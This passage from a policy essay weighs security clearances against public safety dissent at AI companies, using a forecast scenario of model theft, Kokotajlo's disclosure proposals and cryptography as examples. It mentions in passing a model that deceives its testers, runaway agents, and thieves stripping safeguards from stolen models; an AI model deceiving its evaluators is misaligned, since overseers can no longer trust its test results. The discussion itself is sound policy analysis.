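The same story contains the best argument on the other side. In February 2027, before OpenBrain's staff need security clearances, Chinese spies steal one of its models. At that stage, its employees live and go to parties with people from other AI companies. Technical staff at several real AI companies privately thought their security could not withstand a sustained attack by a skilled thief, according to the State Department report that TIME described in 2024. A thief who copied a powerful model could strip out its safeguards, and open debate at the company would not help then.

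Kokotajlo accepts that some things should stay secret. He used to think openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race anyway. He expects the Chinese government to find out what is going on even if the American public doesn't, and notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He would keep the model secure but have companies publish what their best systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access, and employees could criticize the safety case in public without prior approval.

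This answer works better for some dangers than for others. A company can announce that its model deceives its testers without helping anyone steal the model. But publishing the details of the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 would have helped criminals exploit them. Details of a model's ability to design weapons may also be dangerous to publish.

Defenders of clearances can also argue that safety experts are of little use if they are excluded from classified discussions. A general deciding whether to rely on a model needs someone who can explain how it fails, and that person has to know the plan. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers the extreme case, in which the US government develops AGI under its direct control. It notes that private developers now work with minimal oversight, and proposes seven safety features for a government project.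 A secret project with strong independent testing could well be safer than an open company that ignored its staff.

That is a serious argument, but it depends on the experts remaining free to disagree once they are insiders. Woodruff was an insider, and his warning was heard only after a public scandal.

### Clearing people and classifying work

Much of the argument depends on what would happen without the clearances. If the military would use a model on a secret network anyway, clearing a safety researcher deprives the public of almost no warnings, because she could not have discovered the model's faults there without a clearance. Once cleared, she can at least report them to the project's officials. In that case the secrecy of the work, not her clearance, keeps outsiders uninformed, and more cleared safety staff would help.

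Secrecy weakens safety dissent when officials extend it to work that people could previously discuss. Researchers could describe runaway agents and unsolved alignment problems in 2026 because companies had done that research in their own laboratories with their own money. If the same tests moved to national security agencies, as Ball fears, someone with Robinson's knowledge could say far less about it.

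This may happen first in cryptography, if the National Security Agency goes ahead with a clearance requirement. The agency could limit the damage by requiring clearances only for people who handle working attack methods, and by letting researchers say how serious a weakness is and whether anyone has fixed it.
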